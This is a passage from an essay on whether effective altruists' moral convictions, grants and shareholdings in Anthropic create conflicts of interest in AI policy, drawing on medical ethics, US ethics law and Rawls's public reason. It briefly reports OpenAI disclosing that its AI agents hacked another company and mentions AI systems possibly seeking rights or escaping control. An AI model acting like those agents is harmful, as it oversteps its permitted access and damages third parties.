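| 5% | 95 of 140 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 95 of 365 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 95 of 725 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 95 of 950 | 10% | 10% |

If an alarmist adviser warns about 70 percent of safe models, her warning raises the senator's estimate that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 13 percent. If she warns about 95 percent of them, she says the same thing whatever the tests show, and the senator learns nothing from her. For a warning to push the estimate below 10 percent, the adviser would have to warn about a larger share of safe models than of dangerous ones, and nobody accuses effective altruists of that. A critic who proves that they exaggerate therefore gives the senator a reason to return to her original estimate, but not a reason to think the model is safe.

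If even the serious alarmist examines a model and doesn't warn about it, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 percent (last column). Critics tend to overlook this, but people who suspect EA-linked evaluators of raising false alarms should be reassured when those evaluators clear a model.

An adviser's morals can raise her false-alarm rate even if she is honest. If she thinks missing a real danger is 3 times as bad as raising a false alarm, she should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 25 percent. If she thinks it is 19 times as bad, she should warn above 5 percent. Someone who counts future generations will think missing an extinction risk is far worse than that, so she will warn at a tiny probability. A senator who asks her "Should we be worried?" gets an answer that mixes her values with her knowledge. The senator would do better to ask how likely the danger is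 and what evidence she has, and then decide how much risk to accept.

The adviser may inflate the probability too, especially if her career depends on donors who share her fears, but a second opinion helps a great deal. Suppose the senator puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 26 percent after a warning from an adviser who flags 30 percent of safe models. She then asks someone with no ties to the movement, who flags 95 percent of dangerous models and only 5 percent of safe ones, to examine the tests separately. If he also warns her, the probability rises to about 87 percent. If he doesn't, it falls to about 2 percent. His opinion matters much more than the adviser's philosophy, provided that he forms it independently.

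Nobody can measure how often warnings of human extinction are false alarms, since extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. Listeners have to judge such warnings by the smaller predictions of the people who make them. *The Economist* credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress, and says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios described on their blogs years ago. A fair count would also include warnings that were followed by little harm. In 2019 OpenAI, whose research director was Dario Amodei, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Delaying the release by a few months had little downside, but the episode should make listeners a little more sceptical of similar warnings.

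Some of the best evidence that AI is dangerous comes from people with a motive to hide it. OpenAI, which sells AI agents, disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. The disclosure embarrassed OpenAI, so people can believe it without trusting effective altruists.

### Tests of belief for office

Liberal states have a long history of excluding people from office for their beliefs. England's Test Act of 1673 required officeholders to take communion in the Church of England. The future James II, a Catholic, gave up command of the navy rather than comply. Some Protestant dissenters took Anglican communion just often enough to qualify and then went back to their own chapels, so the test kept out only those who wouldn't pretend.

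A test for effective altruism would probably fail in the same way. Many people have dropped the label because it became a liability. An official who asked applicants whether they were effective altruists would identify the candid ones, but anyone who accepted Sidgwick's secret morality would feel free to say no.

Article VI of the US Constitution states that "no religious Test shall ever be required" as a qualification for federal office. In *Torcaso v. Watkins* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled under the First Amendment that Maryland couldn't deny a notary his commission for refusing to declare a belief in God. Effective altruism is not obviously a religion, so Article VI may not protect its adherents directly. But the reason for the ban applies to them too, since a citizen's convictions don't by themselves make her unfit to serve.

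The Court has also limited political tests for public jobs. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), it sided with Republican employees whom a new Democratic sheriff in Illinois had fired or threatened to fire over their party loyalties, though it allowed an exception for policymaking posts. It refined that exception in *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), after a Democratic public defender in New York tried to dismiss two Republican assistants. Under *Branti*, an employer has to show that party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively. Justice Stevens pointed out that a state university's football coach makes policy, but nobody thinks Republicans make better coaches than Democrats. But a governor's speechwriters may need to share the governor's beliefs.

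By this reasoning, a president who wants rapid AI development can turn down an effective altruist as his AI adviser, because the adviser's job is to advance his policy. Firing an engineer who measures error rates at a government testing centre would be much harder to justify. Both cases concerned party loyalty, so it is uncertain how a court would treat membership of a philosophical movement. The rulings also don't determine whom a legislator should believe or limit whom a private think tank can hire. Separate federal ethics rules cover financial interests.

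Voters can consider whatever they like, and when John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960, many Protestants feared that a Catholic would take orders from the Pope. He told ministers in Houston that he wouldn't, and that he would resign if his office required him to violate his conscience or the national interest. A senator could similarly ask an effective altruist what she would do if her duty to citizens conflicted with the good of humanity. Her answer might be insincere, but it would give the senator something specific to hold her to.

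### Giving and other sacrifices

Singer also points to what effective altruists give up. For someone earning $60,000, the movement's 10 percent pledge means giving away $6,000 a year. He notes that some committed themselves to AI safety before ChatGPT existed, when few people took the subject seriously. A person who only wanted money or status would probably have done something else.

Effective altruists' giving to charity is good evidence against greed, but it doesn't show good judgment. *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (Veit, 2026) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who calls effective altruists "cheerful, friendly, curious, and smart" but also prone to groupthink and paranoia. Caplan thinks AI is so promising that the harm from their efforts to curtail it is likely to outweigh all the good their earlier charity did. He may be wrong about AI, but the amount they give to charity wouldn't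 show that.

Sacrifice is even less reassuring to someone who fears zeal. Critics of consequentialism worry about a person who would deceive a legislature to save humanity, and such a person might gladly give away half her salary. Although her donations make it less likely that she would lie for money, they may make it more likely that she would lie for the cause.

Promises to give later are weaker evidence than gifts already made. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Bankman-Fried said he went into finance to earn a fortune he could donate. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The New Republic reports that after his business collapsed, he admitted to a journalist that his altruism had been a way to make the scramble for wealth and power look noble. The size of the sacrifice also matters, since a billionaire who gives away half of $10 billion still has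 $5 billion.

A sacrifice is the strongest evidence of honesty when it hurts the person's own cause. An evaluator who publicly withdraws an alarming result after finding a mistake loses some credibility, and so does the campaign for safety rules. Neither greed nor zeal would explain the withdrawal. Karnofsky's public warning that his movement might attract dangerous maximisers is a modest example, since it gave his opponents an argument they could use.

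### What membership can predict

DataRepublican draws conclusions about effective altruists from a list of traits. She says that many of them consider only humans when they think about global health, but "equally many don't". She then generalises that effective altruists "do not necessarily consider themselves to be humanity's advocates". If her estimate is right, senators can learn almost nothing from this generalisation about the particular effective altruist in front of them.

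Critics have also accused the movement of opposite things. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) charged that effective altruist think tanks had used their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish agenda and cast AI as a new arms race. In 2026 officials in the Trump administration accused the movement of holding America back in that race. Each charge may be true of different people, but then a legislator can't tell which one applies to an adviser just from knowing that the adviser is an effective altruist.

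Effective altruists disagree in public about whether to slow AI down. Most seem to favour slowing it, but one who co-founded an AI company argues for going faster, because he thinks AI could do enormous good for people alive today, for example by curing ageing. He expects even AI systems with goals unlike ours to mostly trade with humans and seek legal rights rather than overthrow governments. A prominent effective altruist called him a sellout and a traitor, which supports the charge of groupthink. But others thanked him for making the case, and one said someone with such beliefs could still call himself an effective altruist.

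They also disagree about regulation. The same co-founder thinks societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily, and that pushing for more rules on AI will probably produce too many. Another member replied that governments badly under-regulate AI even if it never escapes human control, since a foreign power could steal a model that speeds up AI research.

Effective altruists also disagree about whether to work at AI companies. Some think a safety researcher can do the most good inside a company. Others say that the movement has become a recruiting scheme for Anthropic, and that its members should be rallying the public against the companies. *The Economist* gives the second group some support, writing that effective altruists have probably sped up AI by helping to found rival labs. A senator who consulted a member of each camp could get opposite advice on whether to trust Anthropic's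 own safety tests.

Effective altruists also differ on matters beyond AI policy. In *In defence of effective altruism* (2023), the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q) says that the movement in Australia focuses much more on how best to help poor people, while the American branch looked to him more like part of crypto culture. A Canadian attendee at the movement's New York conference in October 2026 told AFP that the movement was "values-based" and not "identity-based", and that people could interpret the values differently. Because no leader speaks for all effective altruists, it is unfair to blame every member for what one does, but Robinson can't vouch for them either.

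An effective altruist in AI policy probably takes catastrophic risk seriously and supports more testing than the average technology lobbyist. Suppose 80 percent of effective altruists and 55 percent of other experts support a testing bill. A senator who knows only that a witness is an effective altruist should put the chance that the witness supports the bill at 80 percent rather than 55. If she has already read the witness's article opposing the bill, learning that the witness is an effective altruist should barely change her estimate.

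Dishonesty is hard to predict from moral views, because most people in any profession probably don't set out to deceive legislators. Suppose 2 percent of effective altruists would falsify a test result for a committee, compared with 1 percent of other advisers. Both figures are invented, and the higher one assumes the critics are right about effective altruists' ethics. A senator who refused to hear any effective altruist would turn away 49 honest advisers for every dishonest one, and 1 in 100 of the advisers she heard instead would still be dishonest. Asking every adviser for the data behind the result would give her a chance of catching the liars in both groups.

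## Whether a moral conviction is a conflict of interest

An adviser who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest when she advises on rules for that company, however honest she is. Some critics would say the same of an adviser who believes AI might kill everyone. People with a conflict usually have to disclose the interest, get rid of it or step aside. If convictions counted as conflicts, many effective altruists could not work on AI policy.

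### Primary and secondary interests

The idea that a secondary interest may distort judgment about a primary one comes from medicine. The field's most widely used definition of a conflict of interest is in the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). A doctor's primary interest is her patients' welfare. Her secondary interests include money, but also promotion, recognition and the wish to help friends and family. The definition derives from the work of Dennis Thompson, who, as Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth point out in *Understanding “interests”* (2025), stressed that secondary interests are not illegitimate in themselves.

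A conflict is more severe if the secondary interest is likely to affect decisions and if the resulting harm would be serious. The interest is more likely to affect decisions when it is valuable, when it is long-standing, and when the person has a lot of discretion. A consulting fee is therefore more worrying when a doctor chooses a drug alone than when a committee reviews the choice.

Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than conviction. A rule can bar anyone who owns more than $10,000 of a company's shares, but it can't set a similar threshold for attachment to a theory. This is a good reason to regulate money first, though it doesn't show that money distorts judgment more than conviction does.

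An effective altruist who advises a legislature on AI has a primary duty to give accurate information and serve the public. Her wish to prevent human extinction doesn't look like a secondary interest, since the public shares it, and nobody thinks a doctor has a conflict of interest because she wants her patients to live. The wish becomes a competing interest when it gives her a reason to do something her job forbids, such as distorting a test result.

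A moral conviction can be more dangerous than a financial interest in one respect, because the person who holds it may reject the ranking of interests that the standard definition takes for granted. A doctor with shares in a drug company will usually agree that her patient should come first, even if the shares tempt her. An official who believes that trillions of future people depend on her may think that they should come before the citizens she serves.

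Wiersma and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine. An Australian fertility company told its doctors that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. The philosopher Christopher Mayes argues that if nobody can say which interest is primary, the idea of a conflict of interest stops making sense. Wiersma and colleagues reply that two obligations can conflict even if neither ranks above the other. The problem is smaller in government, because the law and an official's oath determine whom she serves, whatever she privately believes.

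### The dispute in medical ethics

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that beliefs shouldn't count as conflicts of interest. They begin with a 2005 lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco, in which a Scottish judge thought the company's highly paid experts were less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had dedicated their careers to the research. A senator would be reasoning the same way if they trusted an AI company's lobbyist over an unpaid safety researcher because the researcher seemed like a zealot.

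Bero and Grundy offer three tests for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest:

- Elimination: a person could in theory get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but she can't get rid of her training or beliefs.
- Direction: a conflict biases people in a consistent direction, as when company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product.
- Reach: a conflict can spread far beyond one person, because a sponsor can distort a whole field of research.

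By the elimination test, an effective altruist's view that everyone's welfare counts equally is not a conflict of interest, because she can't get rid of it as she could sell shares in Anthropic. The direction test gives a less clear result. Effective altruists disagree about whether to slow AI down, but one who thinks extinction is likely will almost always favour caution. By the reach test, funders are a greater concern than individuals. One adviser's belief affects only her own advice, whereas a grantmaker that pays hundreds of people with similar beliefs can influence a whole debate. Bero and Grundy compare sponsorship to a megaphone. Their evidence concerns companies with products to sell, but their reasoning implies that critics should worry more about Coefficient Giving's budget than about anyone's moral views.

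The elimination test is the weakest of the three. A judge has a conflict of interest if her brother is on trial before her, even though she can't stop being his sister. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can create conflicts, and say people can manage these conflicts by reorganising their responsibilities. But a judge could also hand over a case about which she has strong moral views. Whether people can give up an interest affects what to do about it, not whether it distorts their judgment.

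Bero and Grundy have a better argument about who ends up excluded. They cite a study of expert committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. Each time an expert stepped aside over an "intellectual conflict of interest", the decision favoured industry, and no expert had ever lost a place for supporting a drug. Similarly, an AI panel that excluded people who had published warnings about catastrophe, but kept people who had published enthusiastic work about AI, would look neutral while leaning towards the companies.

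They also warn that if every belief counts as a conflict, conflicts will seem so common that nobody will try to address the financial ones. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, answer that this warning is based more on anxiety than on evidence. They see no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts. Psychological research suggests that people will change their behaviour to win respect or avoid disapproval, as well as for money. These motives also tend to occur together, as when a promotion brings both a higher salary and more prestige.

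Some of their examples of harm are stronger than others. They blame scientific curiosity for the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to see what would happen. That is a clear case of researchers betraying a primary duty, although racism surely contributed. They also mention Christian legislators who blocked public funding for research on embryonic stem cells. Voters may elect a legislator because of his views on embryos, so he isn't obviously neglecting his duty when he acts on them, though an unelected adviser would have less of an excuse.

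*Beyond Money*, a paper about doctors who refuse on moral grounds to provide some treatments, explains how acting on a conviction can serve a doctor's own interests. It may bring her recognition from colleagues who share the conviction, and it protects her sense of integrity. An effective altruist who decided that AI was fairly safe might similarly lose friends, status and the purpose of her career. This pressure pushes predictably towards the view that AI is dangerous, so it would satisfy Bero and Grundy's direction test more easily than a belief in impartiality does.

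There is little evidence on how much non-financial interests matter. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) found mainly a few observational studies that other researchers had rarely replicated. In one sample of 200 clinical trials, 57 percent disclosed financial interests and only 4 percent disclosed non-financial ones, but nobody knows how much of the gap comes from underreporting. The paper also describes the extreme case of William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects. He was later so sure that another drug also caused them that he falsified data to prove it. Having been right about thalidomide may have made him more confident.

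McBride's duty was to report what his experiment showed, and his conviction gave him a reason to want a particular answer. An effective altruist who measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon is in a similar position if she thinks an alarming result would save lives. Her conviction then creates the same kind of risk as owning shares would. But when a senator asks an adviser whether a law is worth passing, the adviser has to draw on her convictions to answer, and the senator mainly needs to know what they are.

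Medical institutions have not settled the matter either. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, a statement by the World Association of Medical Editors, lists political and religious beliefs among competing interests. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* describes British rules for people who write clinical guidelines, under which they have an interest if they have publicly expressed a clear opinion on the subject or hold office in an advocacy group. Under such rules, an effective altruist who had publicly called for a pause in AI development would have to declare it, but one who only privately wanted a pause might not.

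### What American law covers

American federal conflict-of-interest law concentrates on money and relationships. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the basic criminal statute, bars an executive-branch employee from taking part personally and substantially in a government matter that will affect her financial interests. The same bar applies if the matter will affect the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation she serves as an officer or employee, or an employer with whom she is negotiating for a job. *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) covers the executive branch, independent agencies, Federal Reserve banks and the District of Columbia's government, but not congressional staff.

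A separate rule on impartiality, the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), covers matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. An official should step aside, or get her agency's permission, if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality because of her ties to one of the parties. These include ties to close relatives, anyone she has worked for in the last year, and organisations in which she actively participates. Her agency can still let her take part if its need for her outweighs the doubt.

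Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), serving as an organisation's official or spokesperson counts as active participation, and spending a lot of time promoting its programmes can count too. Paying dues or donating money does not count by itself. The 2012 edition also has a note that nothing in the section suggests an employee should stay out of a matter "because of his political, religious or moral views".

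| An official's tie or belief | Criminal statute (section 208) | Impartiality rule (section 2635.502) |
|---|---|---|
| She or her husband owns shares in Anthropic | Bars her from matters that would affect their value | Also applies if Anthropic is a party |
| She left a job at Anthropic six months ago and kept no shares | Doesn't apply | Applies if Anthropic is a party |
| She is a spokesperson for an effective altruist charity | Applies if she is also an officer or employee | Applies if the charity is a party |
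| She gives 10 percent of her income to charity | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| She thinks AI may cause human extinction | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

A belief can disqualify an official only if she has in effect already decided. In the late 1970s the Federal Trade Commission considered restricting television advertising aimed at children. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had publicly criticised such advertising, and trade groups sued to remove him from the proceeding. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court let him stay. It held that someone making a general rule should be disqualified only on a clear and convincing showing of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Officials who make rules, like legislators, need opinions about policy.

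Courts are stricter when an agency judges a particular company than when it makes a general rule. An effective altruist on a commission could therefore write that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and still vote on a testing rule, but she probably couldn't announce that OpenAI had broken the rule and then judge the case.

A longtermist can come close to having a closed mind. Suppose a testing rule imposes costs equivalent to 10,000 lives, and a commissioner thinks it would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. After reading new research, she lowers her estimate to one in 10 million. If she counts only the eight billion people alive now, the expected benefit falls from 80,000 lives to 800, and she should change her vote. If she also counts a trillion future people, it falls from about 10 million lives to about 100,000, and she should still support the rule. No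 court would disqualify her for this calculation, but a senator at her confirmation hearing could fairly ask what evidence would change her mind.

### Shares, marriages and grants

The financial ties between the movement and Anthropic are easier to judge than anyone's beliefs. In 2021, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round, which Tallinn led. The estate of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt company sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Moskovitz said he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to address safety and security. He promised to put any returns back into his philanthropy.

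In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company, and he left the board in 2024. In September 2023 Matheny, the head of RAND, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. He also recommended licensing advanced AI that year. RAND said it had reviewed his seat on the trust and that he had no financial stake. Anthropic later announced that he had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. His departure removed the conflict, though a critic could ask why he had accepted the seat.

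Curi and Caputo report that the memo that circulated in the White House calls the family ties "The Anthropic knot". Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, once shared a house with her brother Dario. Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house and Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela when it gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, where Dario then worked. While Karnofsky directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy, his wife was president of an AI company she had co-founded. If he had held a federal job, section 208 would have treated her shares as his.

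The public knows that these ties exist but not how much most of them are worth, because private companies don't have to publish a list of their shareholders. When a company goes public in the United States, its filings show the holdings of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent. Anthropic's filings would therefore show Daniela Amodei's stake but perhaps not those of early investors or ordinary employees.

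Many of these shareholders plan to give their gains away. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Suppose a shareholder who has pledged 80 percent owns $100 million of shares, and the price rises by 10 percent. She keeps $2 million of the gain, and charities get $8 million. The pledge greatly reduces her selfish reason to want a higher price. But if she is an effective altruist who thinks those charities will save thousands of lives, she still has a strong reason to want one. Moskovitz's promise to redirect his returns has the same limitation.

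Only selling the shares, or giving them to a charity that sells them, removes the financial conflict of interest. If a charity keeps the shares, it has the conflict instead, and so do the researchers it funds, because it can make more grants when Anthropic does well. If much of the money for AI safety eventually comes from Anthropic's shareholders, a grantee could depend financially on the company without having worked there or owned its shares.

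A career that depends on one grantmaker creates a further problem, even if the grantmaker has no shares. *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010) quotes the policy of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The policy covers only current interests, so a pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying one day is too speculative. By analogy, a think tank has a conflict while Coefficient Giving is considering its grant proposal, but not just because the think tank might apply again in five years.

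That line is sensible for a form people have to fill in, but it misses much of the pressure on researchers. In a small field with one dominant funder, a researcher can expect to need its money again and can guess which conclusions would please it. Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that it supported many people who didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. RAND said it had strict guidelines to stop funders from influencing its analysis. Such rules can prevent a funder from changing a report, but not a researcher from avoiding an unwelcome subject. The funder could help by promising grants for several years at a time, so that a critical paper wouldn't put next year's salaries at risk.

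### When money and conviction part

Critics often claim that EA-linked experts recommend safety rules because the rules benefit Anthropic. Whether that is true depends on the rule. Raji, the Berkeley researcher, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the monopolies of the few companies that could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that licences for the most powerful models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing at the time because it looked "like picking winners".

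People motivated by money and people motivated by moral conviction want the same thing in some cases and opposite things in others. The table compares someone mainly concerned about an AI catastrophe with someone who only wants Anthropic's shares to rise.

| Policy | Fear of catastrophe | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for companies that build advanced AI | Usually favours it | Disputed |
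| Tests that rivals would find harder to pass | Favours it if the tests measure real dangers | Favours it |
| A long pause in training the most powerful models | Often favours it | Probably opposes it |
| Quicker release of Anthropic's next model | Usually opposes it | Favours it |

An adviser who supports tests that rivals would struggle to pass could care mainly about safety or mainly about her shares. Her support for a long pause is stronger evidence of her motive, though it doesn't show that the pause is wise. Suppose a senator thinks the two motives are equally likely. If 60 percent of people who care mainly about safety would recommend the pause, but only 10 percent of those who care mainly about their shares would, her recommendation raises the chance that she cares mainly about safety from 50 to about 86 percent.

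Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions is hard to explain by a desire for that contract, though it may have helped the company recruit staff or win other customers. A critic who wants to prove that profit drives the advice should check whether it always became milder when it began to cost Anthropic money, because family ties and grants can show only that someone had a motive.

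### A fellow, a witness and an official

A congressional fellow paid by a grant owes her first duty to the member she works for. Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He is right by the standard definition, since the fellow may hope for a job with another of the funder's grantees. But the conflict is moderate if she has little discretion, and Senator Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

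The fellow should tell the member of Congress she advises, and the public, who pays her, and she should stay out of any matter that concerns her funder or a company in which it has a stake. Stretton's stricter rule would keep her off every issue on which her funder has a policy interest. That could leave a fellow with nothing to do if a grantmaker worried about AI placed her to advise on AI. If Congress finds the remaining risk too high, it can pay her salary itself. A fellow who has just left an AI company and still owns part of it has a more serious conflict, and should sell her stake before she works on AI bills.

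A witness at a hearing gives advice but has no decision to recuse herself from. She should disclose her funders, her shares, and any close relatives at the companies under discussion. The House of Representatives already requires outside witnesses to list federal grants and foreign government payments related to the hearing, but not grants from private foundations. A simple reform would be to add private grants, provided that the rule also covered money from industry.

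Disclosure has limits, because listeners may not know how to use the information. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more if they had disclosed this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A committee that learns of a witness's grant should therefore also hear from someone who doesn't depend on the same funder.

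Asking witnesses to declare whether they are effective altruists would have the same weakness as a test of belief for office. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues describe a better approach from a debate about circumcision in a Danish medical journal. Authors could state their position on circumcision instead of disclosing their religion. A witness on AI could say whether she supports the bill, how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and how much weight she gives to future generations. The committee would learn more from these answers than from a label, and a nationalist or an investor could answer similar questions.

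An official who regulates her former employer has the most serious conflict of the three, because she may decide whether it can release a product or win a contract. If she still owns shares, she should sell them or recuse herself until she does. The impartiality rule also covers a former employer for one year, but friendships often last longer. A regulator who spent five years at Anthropic may still have dinner with its staff after eighteen months in government. She can reasonably help write rules for the whole industry, but someone else should decide cases about Anthropic until those ties have weakened. If she starts negotiating to go back, section 208 applies immediately.

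### Who may test the models

Evaluators often combine all these problems. They may have worked at the companies whose models they test, taken grants from the companies' investors, and chosen the job because they fear a catastrophe. Some bills in Congress would create independent verification organisations, which are evaluators licensed by the government. ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a forum post by someone who works in AI safety, lists conditions that people involved in drafting bills had reportedly discussed. The account comes from private conversations and includes no draft text, so the conditions may never appear in a bill:

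- Evaluators would have to be for-profit companies.
- They couldn't hire anyone who had recently left a leading AI company, even if that person owned no shares.
- They couldn't take money from funders affiliated with AI companies.

The writer fears that such rules would exclude METR and other experienced evaluators, while start-ups with investors in Silicon Valley would qualify.

The for-profit condition is hard to defend. A company that sells evaluations wants repeat business, and its customers would prefer favorable results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A nonprofit evaluator can also have a conflict of interest, but requiring it to make a profit wouldn't remove the conflict. It would be better to stop AI companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators,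 for example by charging the companies a fee and letting an agency assign the work.

A ban on hiring recent employees addresses a real risk, since people may go easy on former colleagues or hope to return. But it would also keep a former Anthropic employee from testing Google's models, where she has no old loyalty, and it could exclude the people who know best where to look. Suppose an evaluator staffed by former company employees finds 90 percent of dangerous models but hides a quarter of its findings about models from its staff's old employer. It would still report about 68 percent of that employer's dangerous models, more than a firm with no such ties that finds 60 percent and reports them all. If the first evaluator hid half its findings, it would report only 45 percent, and the second firm would be better. A cooling-off period that applied only to a person's own former employer would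 address most of the risk and keep most of the expertise.

The ban on money from company-affiliated funders is the best justified, because it concerns a current financial interest. An evaluator whose main donor owns shares in Anthropic has a reason to favour Anthropic and be harsh on OpenAI, so declining to evaluate Anthropic's models wouldn't be enough. But the writer thinks the condition might disqualify every organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A fairer rule would depend on whether the funder still has a stake and how much of the evaluator's budget it provides. It would also have to apply to start-up investors. The writer says one person favoured a Y Combinator-funded evaluator over METR, and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was Y Combinator's president until 2019.

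None of these conditions covers an evaluator's moral convictions, and it is hard to see how a licence could. Bero and Grundy's proposal for panels that award research grants is more promising. They would choose a chair with no financial conflicts, limit members who have them to less than half the panel, and make those members leave when a relevant application comes up. The organisers would also ask members to describe their outlooks and then look for people who disagreed with them, but nobody would have to leave because of a belief.

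A government could staff an AI testing panel in the same way, with someone who fears extinction, someone who thinks the fear is exaggerated, and someone more worried about discrimination. They would agree on the test and on what counts as failure before seeing any results. This would make it harder for evaluators to move the threshold later, whether they hoped for an alarming result or a reassuring one.

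## What legitimacy requires of people who shape policy

A panel of AI testers could have no conflicts of interest and still have no right to decide how much risk a country should take. Influence over policy is legitimate only if citizens have a reason to accept results they dislike. Some philosophers look for that reason in the arguments behind a law, others in the procedure that produced it. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, questions why knowing best would entitle anyone to decide.

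Legitimacy also requires different things of people in different roles. An advocate campaigns for a law, an outside adviser, such as a think-tank researcher, helps officials write it, and an official makes or enforces it. A director of an AI company decides what the company builds and sells.

### Reasons other people could accept

People who are free to think for themselves end up with different religions and moral theories. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls 1997) treats this disagreement as permanent and asks what reasons citizens can fairly give each other for laws that bind them all. Rawls says people use political power properly only if they sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and can reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. In 1553 the authorities in Calvin's Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but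 nobody could expect him to accept them as a free and equal citizen. Rawls's standard is demanding because the state enforces its laws. He held that political power "is always coercive power" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Justification*).

Secular moral theories get no special treatment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Jonathan Quong points out that utilitarianism counts as a "nonpublic" doctrine, just as religious doctrines do. Someone who wants the government to license advanced AI might offer any of these arguments:

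- An AI system could help terrorists kill thousands of Americans. This appeals to the common defense and the general welfare, which any citizen can accept as reasons.
- Americans owe a working country to the people who will live there after them. Rawls would probably accept this, since he counts the Constitution's concern for "our posterity" among public values and thinks of a political society as lasting indefinitely.
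- It would be an overwhelming loss if trillions of possible people never came to exist. This depends on a disputed moral theory, so it can't justify the law by itself.

The boundary between concern for posterity and longtermism isn't firm. Quong lists justice for future generations among the questions that critics think public reason can't settle. Nationalist arguments also have to meet the standard of public reason, and Dossier's complaint that effective altruists neglect their duties to God would fail it.

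Rawls applied this standard only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and he allowed legislators to vote on other laws according to their wider beliefs. A rule that makes companies report accidents looks like an ordinary law, but a ban on publishing a model's code might restrict free speech, and cutting pensions to pay for protection against extinction would raise a question of basic justice. Critics reply that the distinction is hard to apply because almost everything a government does affects someone's rights or resources.

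Rawls's standard of public reason applies most strictly to judges, officials and candidates. He exempted universities, churches and private associations, so longtermists can argue as they like on the movement's forum. But in an earlier book, quoted in the Theopolis Institute's critical essay *Tyranny of Public Reason* (2012), he extended the ideal to citizens engaged in political advocacy and to groups that support candidates. He didn't mention outside advisers, but an official who adopts an adviser's draft has to be able to defend it with public reasons. A company director doesn't need public reasons to decide what to sell, but she does need them when she lobbies, because she is then engaged in political advocacy.

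### Whether public reason silences conviction

Religious critics object that this standard asks believers to leave out their deepest reasons. A longtermist could make the same complaint. She may think the most important fact about AI is how many people could live in the future, yet she has to talk to senators about fraud instead. Some critics also think respecting people means telling them the whole truth as one sees it.

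Defenders reply that public reason limits what can justify a law, not who may speak. Rawls lets people bring their religion or moral theory into political debate at any time, provided they give public reasons "in due course". He thought the abolitionists and civil rights leaders met this condition, because their religious arguments supported basic constitutional values. He also insisted that the duty is moral, not legal, since a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech. He thought that when people declare their doctrines, they can reassure others that those doctrines support democracy. A longtermist may therefore tell a committee that she cares most about future generations, and then explain why the bill is worth passing for people alive today.

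The reasons an adviser gives in public must be enough to justify a policy without her private ones. She might support a bill that, like the testing rule in the earlier example, is worth its cost only if future people count. If she defends it only by citing the living people it would save, she is offering a pretext and fails Rawls's test of sincerity, even if everything she says is true. A senator can check by asking her whether she would still want the bill if only living people counted.

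Other philosophers, including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, ask for less. They think a law can be legitimate if each citizen has a good reason to accept it, even if no two citizens share a reason. A nationalist could accept tests of AI models to protect Americans, and a longtermist could accept them to protect the future. But the longtermist's reason would justify the tests only to longtermists, so everyone else would need a different one.

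### An equal chance to compete

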